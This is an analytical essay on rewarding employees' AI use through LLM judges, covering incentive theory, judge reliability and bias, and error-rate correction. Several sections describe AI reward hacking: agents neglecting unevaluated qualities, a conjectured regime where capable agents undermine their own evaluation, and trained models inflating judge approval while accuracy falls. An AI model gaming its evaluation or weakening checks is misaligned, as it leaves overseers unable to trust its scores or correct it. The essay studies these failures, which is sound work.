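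Without a judge, the firm loses $20 a month when it pays $0.50 a session. At $0.31, the worker still does 40 genuine sessions and 160 filler sessions, but the firm pays only $62 for $80 of value, a gain of $18. If the firm then cuts the payment to $0.20, genuine sessions are no longer worth the worker's effort, but filler sessions still are. The worker does 200 filler sessions, and the firm pays $40 for work that has no value.

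When filler takes less effort than genuine use, lowering the reward can end genuine use before it ends filler. Gift cards and small bonuses may still work, because many employees have other reasons to use AI well. But a designer who relies on the reward alone needs to know the smallest payment that makes genuine use worth the effort.

### Why correlation is not enough

Gibbons separates two things that determine the best reward rate, scale and alignment. Scale is how much the measure moves for a given amount of effort. If an agent can add a million tokens with one click, the payment per token has to be tiny, but this is only a matter of units. Alignment is the angle between f and g. It determines how much of the possible surplus a scheme can achieve, and changing the payment can't improve alignment.

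A measure may also correlate with results because the same random events affect both, so it may not be worth rewarding. The effect of a reward depends on what people do to raise the measure. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the company's share price, which may rise and fall together with the wider economy. But earnings reflect only short-term actions, so a manager paid for earnings may neglect the long term. Token use and software releases could likewise both rise in busy months, even if rewarding token use produced no extra releases.

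### Which efforts a scoring rule can bring out

Baker's model, in the form Gibbons gives, assumes that effort on one task doesn't make another task harder. But in real jobs, an hour spent on filler may leave one less hour for work. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies a person with a fixed amount of effort to divide. The evaluator sees only scores, and higher scores always give the person a better result. In this setting, doubling every reward doesn't change how the person divides their effort, because only the weight of each score relative to the others matters.

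The paper's main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying improves both scores, while cheating improves only the test score and copying answers improves only the homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. With these numbers, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

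The teacher can succeed here because the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match one hour of study. If each shortcut added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 48 minutes and use the other 12 to raise the scores further. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of exchange is the only obstacle. If replacing the desired effort with a smaller amount of some other effort would always lower at least one score, then a weighted sum of the scores can bring out the desired effort. If a complicated formula that rewards higher scores can bring out the desired effort, a well-chosen weighted sum can too.

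In the worked scheme, six filler sessions take as much effort as one genuine session. If a scheme counts only sessions and the worker cares only about pay, no rule that always pays more for a higher count can motivate genuine use. A quota doesn't always pay more for a higher count, but it also gives the worker no reason to prefer genuine sessions.

A second measure may help even if people can game it too. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a restaurant that can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in at its address. Better food improves both its reviews and its visitor numbers, so if a platform ranks restaurants on both, good cooking may become the cheapest way to rank highly. An employer might similarly combine the number of AI sessions with the number of finished documents that colleagues go on to use. An employee would have to fake each number separately, while genuine sessions can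 raise both.

The calculation works only if the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each score and people respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this requirement by allowing for people who don't fully know the rule or how the scores depend on one another. Amazon's employees disagreed about whether managers considered token counts, so they are closer to these people than to Kleinberg and Raghavan's student.

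### Telling improvement from gaming

An evaluator also has to know which kinds of effort are worth having. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule produces as

improvement = average true quality after people respond − average true quality before

If the result is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The definition leaves out the cost of effort. In the Baker example, a reward rate of 2 counts as improvement because it raises value from 0 to 4, even though the cost of the effort equals that gain.

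Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The hiring data could look the same whether contributing makes people better engineers or better engineers contribute more, but favouring contributors improves applicants only in the first case. The link between AI use and skill is ambiguous in the same way.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. They imagine a procedure that can always find a rule that encourages improvement, or determine that none exists. For two linked variables, such as contributions and skill, they use it to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. Under a mild assumption, such a rule exists only if contributions affect skill, so the result shows the direction of cause and effect. Repeating this for every link gives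 the whole causal structure, which observation alone generally can't provide.

Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, even when the measure doesn't itself cause the goal. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only a consequence of quality and still improves quality, because people find it easier to change both together than to change the consequence alone. Similarly, the number of useful AI workflows an employee builds may be only a sign of skill, but rewarding it could still lead people to learn if learning makes the workflows easier to build.

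Experiments can show which features matter. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods that, under further assumptions, infer causes from how people respond to different published rules. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter and learns by watching what happens when people change them. An employer could likewise reward different uses of AI in different months and see which changes improve the work. A usage count lets an employer avoid measuring the quality of the work, but this experiment would require measuring it at least occasionally.

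### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply multitask theory to AI systems. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation. The paper's argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The quality of a task has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
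3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. Each new tool adds dimensions of quality, because the agent must use it correctly both alone and with other tools.

The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

weight if evaluated = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight if not evaluated = (1 − λ)w

Here w is the dimension's true importance, r is the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The first proposition is that the agent puts too little effort into every dimension the evaluation misses and does worse overall than it could.

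The loss may be small, however. Suppose fluency and accuracy are equally important (w = 1 for each), each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 10 units of effort. The best split is 5 and 5. If the evaluation covers only fluency, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 8 on fluency and 2 on accuracy, and total quality is about 5% lower than with the best split. With λ = 0.9, accuracy gets only 0.1 units and total quality is 23% lower. The proposition proves that there is always some distortion, but how much it matters depends on λ.

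Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight. Developers can often calculate how a reward model, the model that scores answers during training, responds to each dimension, so they could use the index to predict weak spots before releasing an AI system. Ranking dimensions by the index is useful when they all respond to effort in the same way, but the paper is wrong to say that the agent spends too little on an evaluated dimension whenever its index is below 1. In the example with λ = 0.5, lowering r to 0.9 gives fluency an index of 0.95, yet the agent still spends 7.8 units on it instead of the ideal 5. This is because spending depends on how a dimension's index compares with the others, and accuracy's is only 0.5.

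*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, turns the idea into a check of test coverage. A developer lists the qualities that matter and tags each test with the ones it covers. If two tests each cover half of a quality, the library counts 75% of it as covered, on the assumption that each test catches half of what the other misses. The library flags poorly covered qualities, but it can't flag a quality that the developer left off the list.

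The second proposition concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 5 tools create at least 15 dimensions of quality, 20 create 210 and 100 create 5,050. A developer who can test three dimensions per tool covers all 15 with 5 tools, but only 29% with 20 tools and 6% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools are added. The arithmetic shows only that the covered share falls. It counts every interaction equally, though a few may account for most of the value. The first proposition also doesn't prove that a smaller covered share always causes more distortion.

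One objection is that a single judge could assess the whole task at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score can steer an agent in only one direction, but in Baker's model one direction is enough if it is the right one. For example, if f = (2, 1) and g = (4, 2), a reward rate of 0.5 produces exactly the ideal effort. Distortion comes from omitting qualities or weighting them wrongly, and a single score can in principle avoid both. In practice no judge will have perfect weights, so some reward hacking is likely, but the five assumptions don't make it inevitable.

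### Agents that damage the evaluation

The paper ends with two conjectures, which Wang and Huang clearly separate from the proofs. So far the agent has worked within a fixed evaluation, which they call the Goodhart regime. In the Campbell regime, it uses some of its resources to make the evaluation less effective, for instance by producing work that is hard to assess. They conjecture that an agent does this only above some level of capability, where the returns on further task effort have diminished so much that it gains more by weakening the evaluation.

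According to the second conjecture, making an agent more capable can then leave its owner worse off, at least for a while. Improving the evaluation may not help for long if the agent can undermine it faster than the owner can repair it. The argument for the threshold is incomplete, because it assumes without proof that the net benefit of undermining the evaluation changes steadily with capability. Evaluation may also get worse without any attempt to undermine it, because capable agents produce longer and more complex work.

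Wells Fargo's staff came fairly close to such behaviour when they changed customers' contact details, partly so that satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach the customers, though Wang and Huang write that it has never been "cleanly observed in human organizations". The staff needed only access to the records and a strong reason to prevent bad answers, not exceptional abilities, so access may matter as much as capability.

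### When the assumptions fail

The best reward rate in Baker's model depends on f, the value of each kind of effort, which employers often have to guess. If genuine use is worth 1 but the employer believes it is worth 2, the employer will choose a rate of 1 and the real surplus will be zero. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rise far more than releases, so an employer who judges the benefit of AI by commits can easily overestimate it by a factor of two.

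The model also assumes that people do nothing without a reward. Kerr accepts that some employees care about doing their job well, but calls an organisation that relies on this a "fortunate bystander". Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that people do some work without a reward, and that a reward can divert that effort.

Suppose an employee would put in 1 unit of genuine effort without any bonus. With f = (2, 0), and leaving out the employee's enjoyment, the surplus is 1.5, which is more than rewarding the usage count could achieve with an unmotivated employee. If the employee's own motivation survives the reward, a rate of 0.5 raises the surplus to 1.75, but a rate of 1 leaves it at 1.5 because of the added filler. If the reward replaces that motivation, a rate of 1 lowers the surplus to 1, so the firm would do better to offer no reward.

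Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens. Miller and colleagues cite research by Gubler, Larkin and Pierce as evidence that rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds as if it should. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises the assumption, common in research after Kerr, that measuring and paying for a behaviour is enough to get it. Training, a manager's attention or more time to experiment may do more than a larger bonus.

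Finally, Baker's model assumes that g, the credit filler gets, is fixed. But a judge that gives filler a fifth of full credit this month may give it more once employees learn what passes. If the firm keeps paying the best rate for the original judge, 1.92, and disguised filler comes to earn full credit, the surplus falls from 1.92 to 0.15. A firm that had kept the rate at 1 would still have a surplus of 1. On these numbers, the higher rate is better only while filler earns less than about 60% of the credit for genuine use.

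## What counts as genuine use and how to check a judge's verdicts

An employer who sets a reward according to how much filler a judge lets through needs to know that figure, which means first deciding which sessions are filler. A joke typed to reach a quota is an easy case. Others are harder, because a judge of AI use could look for at least five things: effort, relevance to the job, learning, the quality of the output, or value to the organisation. These often point in different directions:

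| Session | Effort | Relevance | Learning | Good output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated query, sent to get a better answer | Little | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Idle play that teaches a skill | Some | No | Yes | No | Later |
| Polished session on a task that needed no AI | A lot | Yes | Little | Yes | None |
| Agent left running that finds something useful | Almost none | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
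| Short query that saves a day | Almost none | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

A judge that looks for effort would reject a short query but accept forty minutes of careful prompting that produced a three-line email. A judge that looks for relevance would accept both but reject idle play. Learning is a poor test for experienced staff, who may learn nothing from their most productive session of the month. Value is closest to what the employer wants, but it may not appear for months and depends partly on luck.

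Use is genuine if the person means it to serve the goal, so a failed experiment counts. Running an agent overnight just to climb a leaderboard doesn't count, even if the agent finds a security flaw. The firm may still want to pay for that discovery, but it would then be rewarding the result rather than the use.

This definition depends on the person's reasons, which the log doesn't record. Suppose two employees paste in the same contract and ask for a summary. One reads it before a meeting, while the other only wants to raise their monthly usage count and closes the window without reading it. The two logs are identical, so a judge that sees only the text has to treat them alike. If every genuine session had the same log as some filler session, a better judge wouldn't help.

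More context sometimes helps. Earlier messages in a conversation may show that a repeated query followed a poor answer. Records outside the chat may show whether anyone opened the agent's report or sent the draft. The employer would have to look at someone's later work to find out whether idle play taught them a skill. A judge that reads only prompts can assess relevance fairly well, as the classifier in the quota study did, but calling its verdicts "genuine use" overstates what it can determine.

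### Labels from people who disagree

Once a firm has settled its criteria, it can have several people label a random sample of sessions and compare the judge's verdicts with the majority label, as in the quota study. The labellers shouldn't see the verdicts, and the sample should leave out any sessions the designer used to write or adjust the judge's instructions, since the judge will probably do better on those.

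A majority label doesn't show how divided the labellers were. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates careless labelling from cases where people reasonably read the criteria in different ways. If the form allows only one answer, a labeller who thinks two answers are defensible has to pick one, and the judge may pick the other.

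Suppose 100 sessions include 30 where either verdict is reasonable, and the labellers happen to choose "genuine" for all 30. Judge A gets the 70 clear sessions right and calls the other 30 filler, so it agrees with the labels 70% of the time. Judge B calls the 30 genuine but gets 10 clear sessions wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. The firm would choose judge B, although judge A made no real mistakes.

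Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by having five commercial language models rate text for toxicity. The judge they picked using the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for several reasonable answers. Toxicity is a different subject, but "genuine use" is probably at least as open to interpretation. A simple improvement is to let labellers mark every answer they find reasonable, or to add a "can't tell" option. If labellers choose "can't tell" for a quarter of sessions, the firm learns that a quarter of its payments will be somewhat arbitrary whichever judge it buys.

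### Agreement beyond chance

In the worked scheme, the judge accepts 90% of genuine sessions and 20% of filler. With 40 genuine and 160 filler sessions, its verdicts come out like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Filler | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 68 | 132 | 200 |

The judge is right about 36 + 128 = 164 sessions, or 82%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a judge that rejected everything would be right about 80%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

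kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match if they were unrelated but each still accepted the same share of sessions. Here the judge accepts 34% of sessions and the true labels accept 20%, so chance agreement is 0.34 × 0.20 + 0.66 × 0.80 = 0.596. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or about 0.55, compared with zero for the judge that rejects everything.

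Kappa also depends on the share of sessions that are genuine. With the same error rates, the judge would have a kappa of 0.70 if 100 of the 200 sessions were genuine, but 0.25 if only ten were. A change in a firm's kappa from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in its staff's behaviour rather than in its judge.

When one label is very common, kappa can become almost meaningless. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the automated extraction of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of a summary's form, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one. The judge in the worked scheme scores 0.64, but the judge that rejects everything scores 0.60, so PABAK has the problem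 that kappa was meant to solve.

Raw agreement remains the most common figure in reports on judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, as the paper suggests, 85% agreement on all pairs would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the ties, which is a good reason to check which items an agreement figure covers.

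The judges' results also varied widely between tests. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. A high public ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a firm's own sessions.

### Two kinds of mistake

Anyone running a reward scheme needs to measure two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of filler the judge accepts, here 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine sessions it rejects, here 10%. In the worked scheme, a false acceptance costs the firm $0.50, while a false rejection denies someone payment for honest work and may discourage them from trying again.

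The share of rewards that goes to filler is different from both of these rates. Of the 68 sessions the judge accepts, 36 are genuine, so its precision is 36/68, or 53%. The firm pays out $34, and $16 of that goes to filler, even though the judge catches four in five filler sessions, because filler sessions far outnumber genuine ones. If there were equal numbers of each, the same judge's precision would be 82%.

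These figures depend on how the firm picks sessions to label. If it labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected sessions, to see plenty of both, about 47 of the accepted ones and 97 of the rejected ones would be filler. The false acceptance rate would then appear to be 47/144, or 33%. The true rate is 20%. The estimate is too high because the sample has equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, while the full set has nearly twice as many rejections. Weighting each label by how common its verdict is in the full set corrects the error.

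An average can also hide large differences between groups. A false rejection rate of 10% could mean 3% for three-quarters of the staff and 31% for the rest, who might write in a second language or do a job whose jargon the judge doesn't recognise. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave significantly lower scores to job interview transcripts from India than to those from the UK on all four qualities it rated, including hireability and storytelling. This doesn't prove error, since the candidates may have differed, but a firm that finds a similar gap should check the labels for each group separately.

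Measuring a judge's false rejection rate takes more labelling than most firms would expect. Estimating a 10% rate to within about six percentage points requires roughly 100 genuine sessions. If one session in five is genuine, a firm has to label about 500 random sessions to find that many, for each job, language or writing style it wants to check.

### Length, order and familiar prose

Some of a judge's errors depend on features of the text unrelated to its merit. Researchers usually test for these errors by showing a judge two answers, changing something irrelevant, and checking whether the verdict changes.

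The best-known bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second, has faded in recent models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers than when they resent the same prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two models from the 2024 generation of judges, and at most 6 per 100 for five models from 2026.

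Small, cheap models can still be badly biased by the order in which answers appear. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. It also gave almost the same verdicts on every run, so a firm that tested it only by repeating the same questions would have found it very reliable. Order hardly matters when a scheme judges sessions one at a time, but it would matter if the judge ranked employees' work side by side.

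The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. For pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a strong preference for the longer answer in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost no preference in GPT-4o, and a mild preference for the shorter answer in Claude Sonnet 4. All five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down a good answer when it was padded.

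The disagreement is probably due in part to method. Comparing ordinary answers mixes the effects of length and quality, while deliberately padding answers comes closer to isolating the effect of length. In a reward scheme, a bias toward length would encourage padding, and a bias against it might lead the judge to turn down a beginner who thinks aloud.

Tone and citations still affect verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge, so a company could assess every session cheaply. But rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of the rewrites may also have made the answer less clear, so marking it down may have been partly right. The tests covered only pairs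 of answers, so the effect on a single session could be larger or smaller.

A judge may also prefer text from its own kind of model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this tendency in models that judge images as well as text, but *Judging the Judges* found that preferences didn't consistently follow the judge's own model family. One explanation, which *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) takes from earlier research, is that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whatever its source. If so, choosing a judge and an assistant from different companies won't necessarily remove the bias. An employee can easily use a chatbot to write filler prompts, and a judge with this bias might accept them more readily than a colleague's hurried note. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a workplace scheme.

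### Language models as raters of people's work

Human managers are an imperfect standard because they rarely use the bottom of a rating scale and give most of their ratings in the middle or just above it. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5-mini's ratings of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. On an ordinary five-point scale, the model put 61% in the middle category and nobody in the lowest.

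When told to give the lowest rating to the worst 20% of executives, the model gave it to 0.2%. Rating five executives at once spread the scores out more, but still only 0.8% got the lowest rating. The model came close to a target distribution when it rated job applications of deliberately varied quality, with five applications and the target in the prompt.

The results were very different when the model had real performance data. In an earlier experiment, human raters saw imperfect but objective signals of how well online workers had done a task, and were too generous when they knew their rating decided a worker's bonus. Given the same information, the model was far more accurate than the raters, came close to the best estimate the data allowed, and didn't become more generous when a bonus was at stake. So an employer would do better to give a judge evidence of results, such as whether colleagues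 accepted a document, than to ask it for a general impression.

Language-model judges aren't always generous, though. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with ratings by people who had experience in the relevant occupation. These workers rated AI answers to job tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant usable without edits, and gave 61.1% of the answers at least a 7. The judges' acceptance rates for the same answers ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every answer the same score. On average, 29 of the 33 set-ups were harsher than the workers.

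Most of these judges were moderately good at predicting which of two answers a worker would prefer, a test developers often use to choose a judge. But a judge can rank five answers correctly and still score all of them below the pass mark. When Lyu and Thompson chose a judge by its ranking, its acceptance rate was off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 points when they chose directly by acceptance rate. A scheme that pays for every session above a threshold should therefore use a judge chosen by acceptance rate.

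Adjusting the scores with human labels brought the overall acceptance rate to within 0.1 points of the workers' rate, but a formula that gave every answer the same probability did about as well. A judge's total can therefore be right even if the judge is poor at identifying which sessions belong in it. Only one worker in the study rated each answer, so a disagreement with the judge could be the worker's mistake.

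### Using what developers did next

If the text of a session can't show whether it was useful, an evaluator can look at what people did afterwards. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI tools that comment on proposed code changes. It counts a suggestion as useful if the developer then fixes the problem the tool pointed out, and counts it against the tool if the developer ignores it.

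A language model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer fixed after the review, then decides which suggestions match which fixes. Whether a suggestion matches a fix is a more specific question than whether a comment was good, and people can check the answer.

The benchmark has judged more than 500,000 pull requests across 18 tools. In over half of the reviewed pull requests, nobody did anything visible after the tool commented, which could mean that the advice was bad or that nobody read it. The default filters require some human response and keep 41% of the data.

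To check the matching, experts labelled 125 suggestions without seeing the judge's decisions. They found 55 matches, 56 non-matches and 14 cases they couldn't decide. The judge agreed with the experts on 95 of the other 111 (85.6%), with a kappa of 0.71. Counting the undecided cases as non-matches would lower agreement to 80%, because the judge had called nine of them matches. The check covers only the last of the three steps, so it wouldn't reveal a suggestion or fix that the model had failed to list.

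Experts also rated 150 of the tools' comments for quality. Developers tended to act more often on suggestions from tools whose comments the experts found more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools. Some tools had only six to eight rated comments, so the result supports only a rough ordering. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

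Whether a developer acts on a suggestion is still only a proxy for its usefulness. Developers may fix what is easy and leave what is important, or agree with a comment and put off the fix. They may also have been about to fix the problem anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter judge that required evidence of a direct response to the comment. It agreed with the main method in 82% of cases (kappa 0.63).

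An employer could borrow the idea and count an AI session when its output turns up in a proposal that went out or in code that colleagues accepted. That would credit the short query that saved a day and the agent that found something useful, and exclude the contract summary that nobody read. But it would give no credit for idle play or a failed experiment, and it would still reward the forty-minute email, because someone sent it. An employee who is paid when AI output gets used would also have a reason to paste it in somewhere, which the developers in the benchmark didn't have because they earned nothing for following a suggestion.

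### Working back to the true share

Even an imperfect judge can help a firm estimate how much of its AI use is genuine. Acceptances come from two sources:

acceptance rate = genuine share × 0.90 + filler share × 0.20

The two shares add up to one, so the equation has a single unknown. In the worked scheme the judge accepts 68 of 200 sessions, or 34%, and rearranging gives

genuine share = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 20%

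which is the true figure, 40 sessions in 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general derivation of this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. It is useful for reporting, because the raw acceptance rate would overstate genuine use by 14 percentage points. It can't repair the payments, since it doesn't identify which 40 sessions are genuine.

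The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes genuine sessions from filler. If a judge accepted 50% of genuine sessions and 40% of filler, the denominator would be only 0.10. A rise in the acceptance rate from 42% to 44%, which could easily be chance, would then double the estimate from 20% to 40%. With the better judge, the same rise would increase the estimate by about three percentage points.

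Uncertainty about the judge's error rates also makes the estimated genuine share uncertain. If the firm estimated the 20% false acceptance rate from 100 labelled filler sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. The estimated genuine share would be 28% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher one.

Rare things are especially hard to count this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of its detections are false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless at such low levels unless the classifier is almost perfect. A firm looking for a few scripted accounts among thousands of honest ones would face the same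 problem.

A detector that finds no filler isn't reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a working AI system, and notes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. If a filler detector is that weak, someone has to read a sample of the sessions it passed.

The most serious failure happens when a firm applies error rates from one group to another. Suppose the sales team's genuine share is 20% and the judge has its usual error rates on that team's sessions. The legal team's genuine share is only 15%, but its filler is better written, and the judge accepts 30% of it. The judge then accepts 39% of the legal team's sessions, and applying the formula with the sales team's error rates gives a genuine share of 27%. The firm would wrongly conclude that the legal team uses AI better than the sales team.

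Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Judges marked two language models' answers to biology exam questions, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it ranked the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each group before comparing them, which requires some of the labelling that the correction was supposed to save.

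Researchers can't always do that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. None of the 164 compared one human reviewer with another, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates also apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

Fiedler also tested a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

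estimate = genuine share among labelled sessions + λ × (acceptance rate overall − acceptance rate among labelled sessions)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the labels, and is about 0.5 for the judge in the worked scheme. Suppose people find that 22% of a random sample is genuine, and the judge accepts 37% of that sample but 34% of all sessions. The sample apparently had a slightly higher share of genuine use than sessions overall, so the estimate drops to 0.22 + 0.5 × (0.34 − 0.37), or 20.5%. A weak judge harms the estimate less here because its λ is small, but it also improves it little. With the judges Lyu and Thompson studied, this kind of adjustment could make an estimate at most about 4% more precise than one based on human labels alone.

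Error rates can also go out of date within a single group. If employees learn to write filler that the judge accepts 40% of the time instead of 20%, the overall acceptance rate rises from 34% to 50%. The formula gives a genuine share of 43% if the firm still uses the old error rates. The firm would then report that genuine use had more than doubled, although employees had only become better at writing filler.

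## What happens when pay depends on the judge

Employees have little reason to disguise filler until a judge's verdict decides who receives money. If an accepted session pays R and a piece of filler takes effort worth c, filler is profitable on average whenever

acceptance rate > c / R

In the worked scheme, an accepted session pays $0.50 and a filler session takes $0.05 of effort, so filler breaks even if the judge accepts 10% of it. The judge accepts 20%, so a filler session brings in $0.10 on average, twice the value of the effort.

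A genuine session passes 90% of the time, so it earns the worker $0.45 on average. It takes $0.30 of effort, which leaves an average gain of $0.15. Filler yields the same average gain when the judge accepts 40% of it. If the judge accepts more than that, a worker who cares only about money has no reason to do genuine sessions.

| Filler the judge accepts | Worker's average gain per filler session | Most profitable month for the worker | Firm's monthly result |
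|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.025 | 40 genuine sessions | +$62 |
| 20% | $0.05 | 40 genuine, 160 filler | +$46 |
| 39% | $0.145 | 40 genuine, 160 filler | +$31 |
| 41% | $0.155 | 200 filler | −$41 |
| 80% | $0.35 | 200 filler | −$80 |

These results assume that a genuine session is worth $2 to the firm even if the judge rejects it. A rise in the judge's error rate from 39% to 41% costs the firm $72 a month for each worker. Raising pay to $1 a session makes filler profitable at error rates above 5%, but filler becomes more profitable than genuine use only above 65%.

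The 20% acceptance rate is an average over past filler, but a worker can choose filler that the judge accepts more often. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of one kind of filler, which made up a quarter of the old filler, and rejects all other filler. A worker who tries filler at random will need five attempts on average, or 25 cents' worth of effort, to earn a first payment. If the worker then repeats whatever earned the payment, the judge accepts 80% of the new filler. The judge would still score the same on the old sessions, but the firm's gain of $46 has become a loss of $80.

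### Approval can rise while quality falls

Developers run a fast version of this experiment when they train a language model to score well with a judge. If the model's scores rise during training while the true quality of its output stays flat or falls, the result is judge hacking.

Much of this research follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one model's scores as the true measure of quality. They used its labels to train weaker scoring models, then trained language models to score well on those. Quality as measured by the first model improved at first and then declined, even as the weaker models' scores kept rising. The problem was less severe with larger scoring models.

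*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found no such early improvement. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on school maths problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a judge that saw the problem but not the correct answer rated each solution. These ratings were the only reward. Wang also tracked the models' real accuracy on 200 other problems but did not use those results in training.

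A judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and the share of correct answers stayed at 33%.

Wang also measured how many wrong answers each judge accepted, using a pass mark that had let through 80% of correct answers before training. For the smaller model, the results with five of the judges were:

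| Judge and size in billions of parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

A wrong maths answer isn't the same as filler, but the table shows how far a false acceptance rate can move from its value on a test. Even the best judge's rate rose from 16% to 47%, past the point where filler beats genuine use in the worked scheme. Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent but had a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

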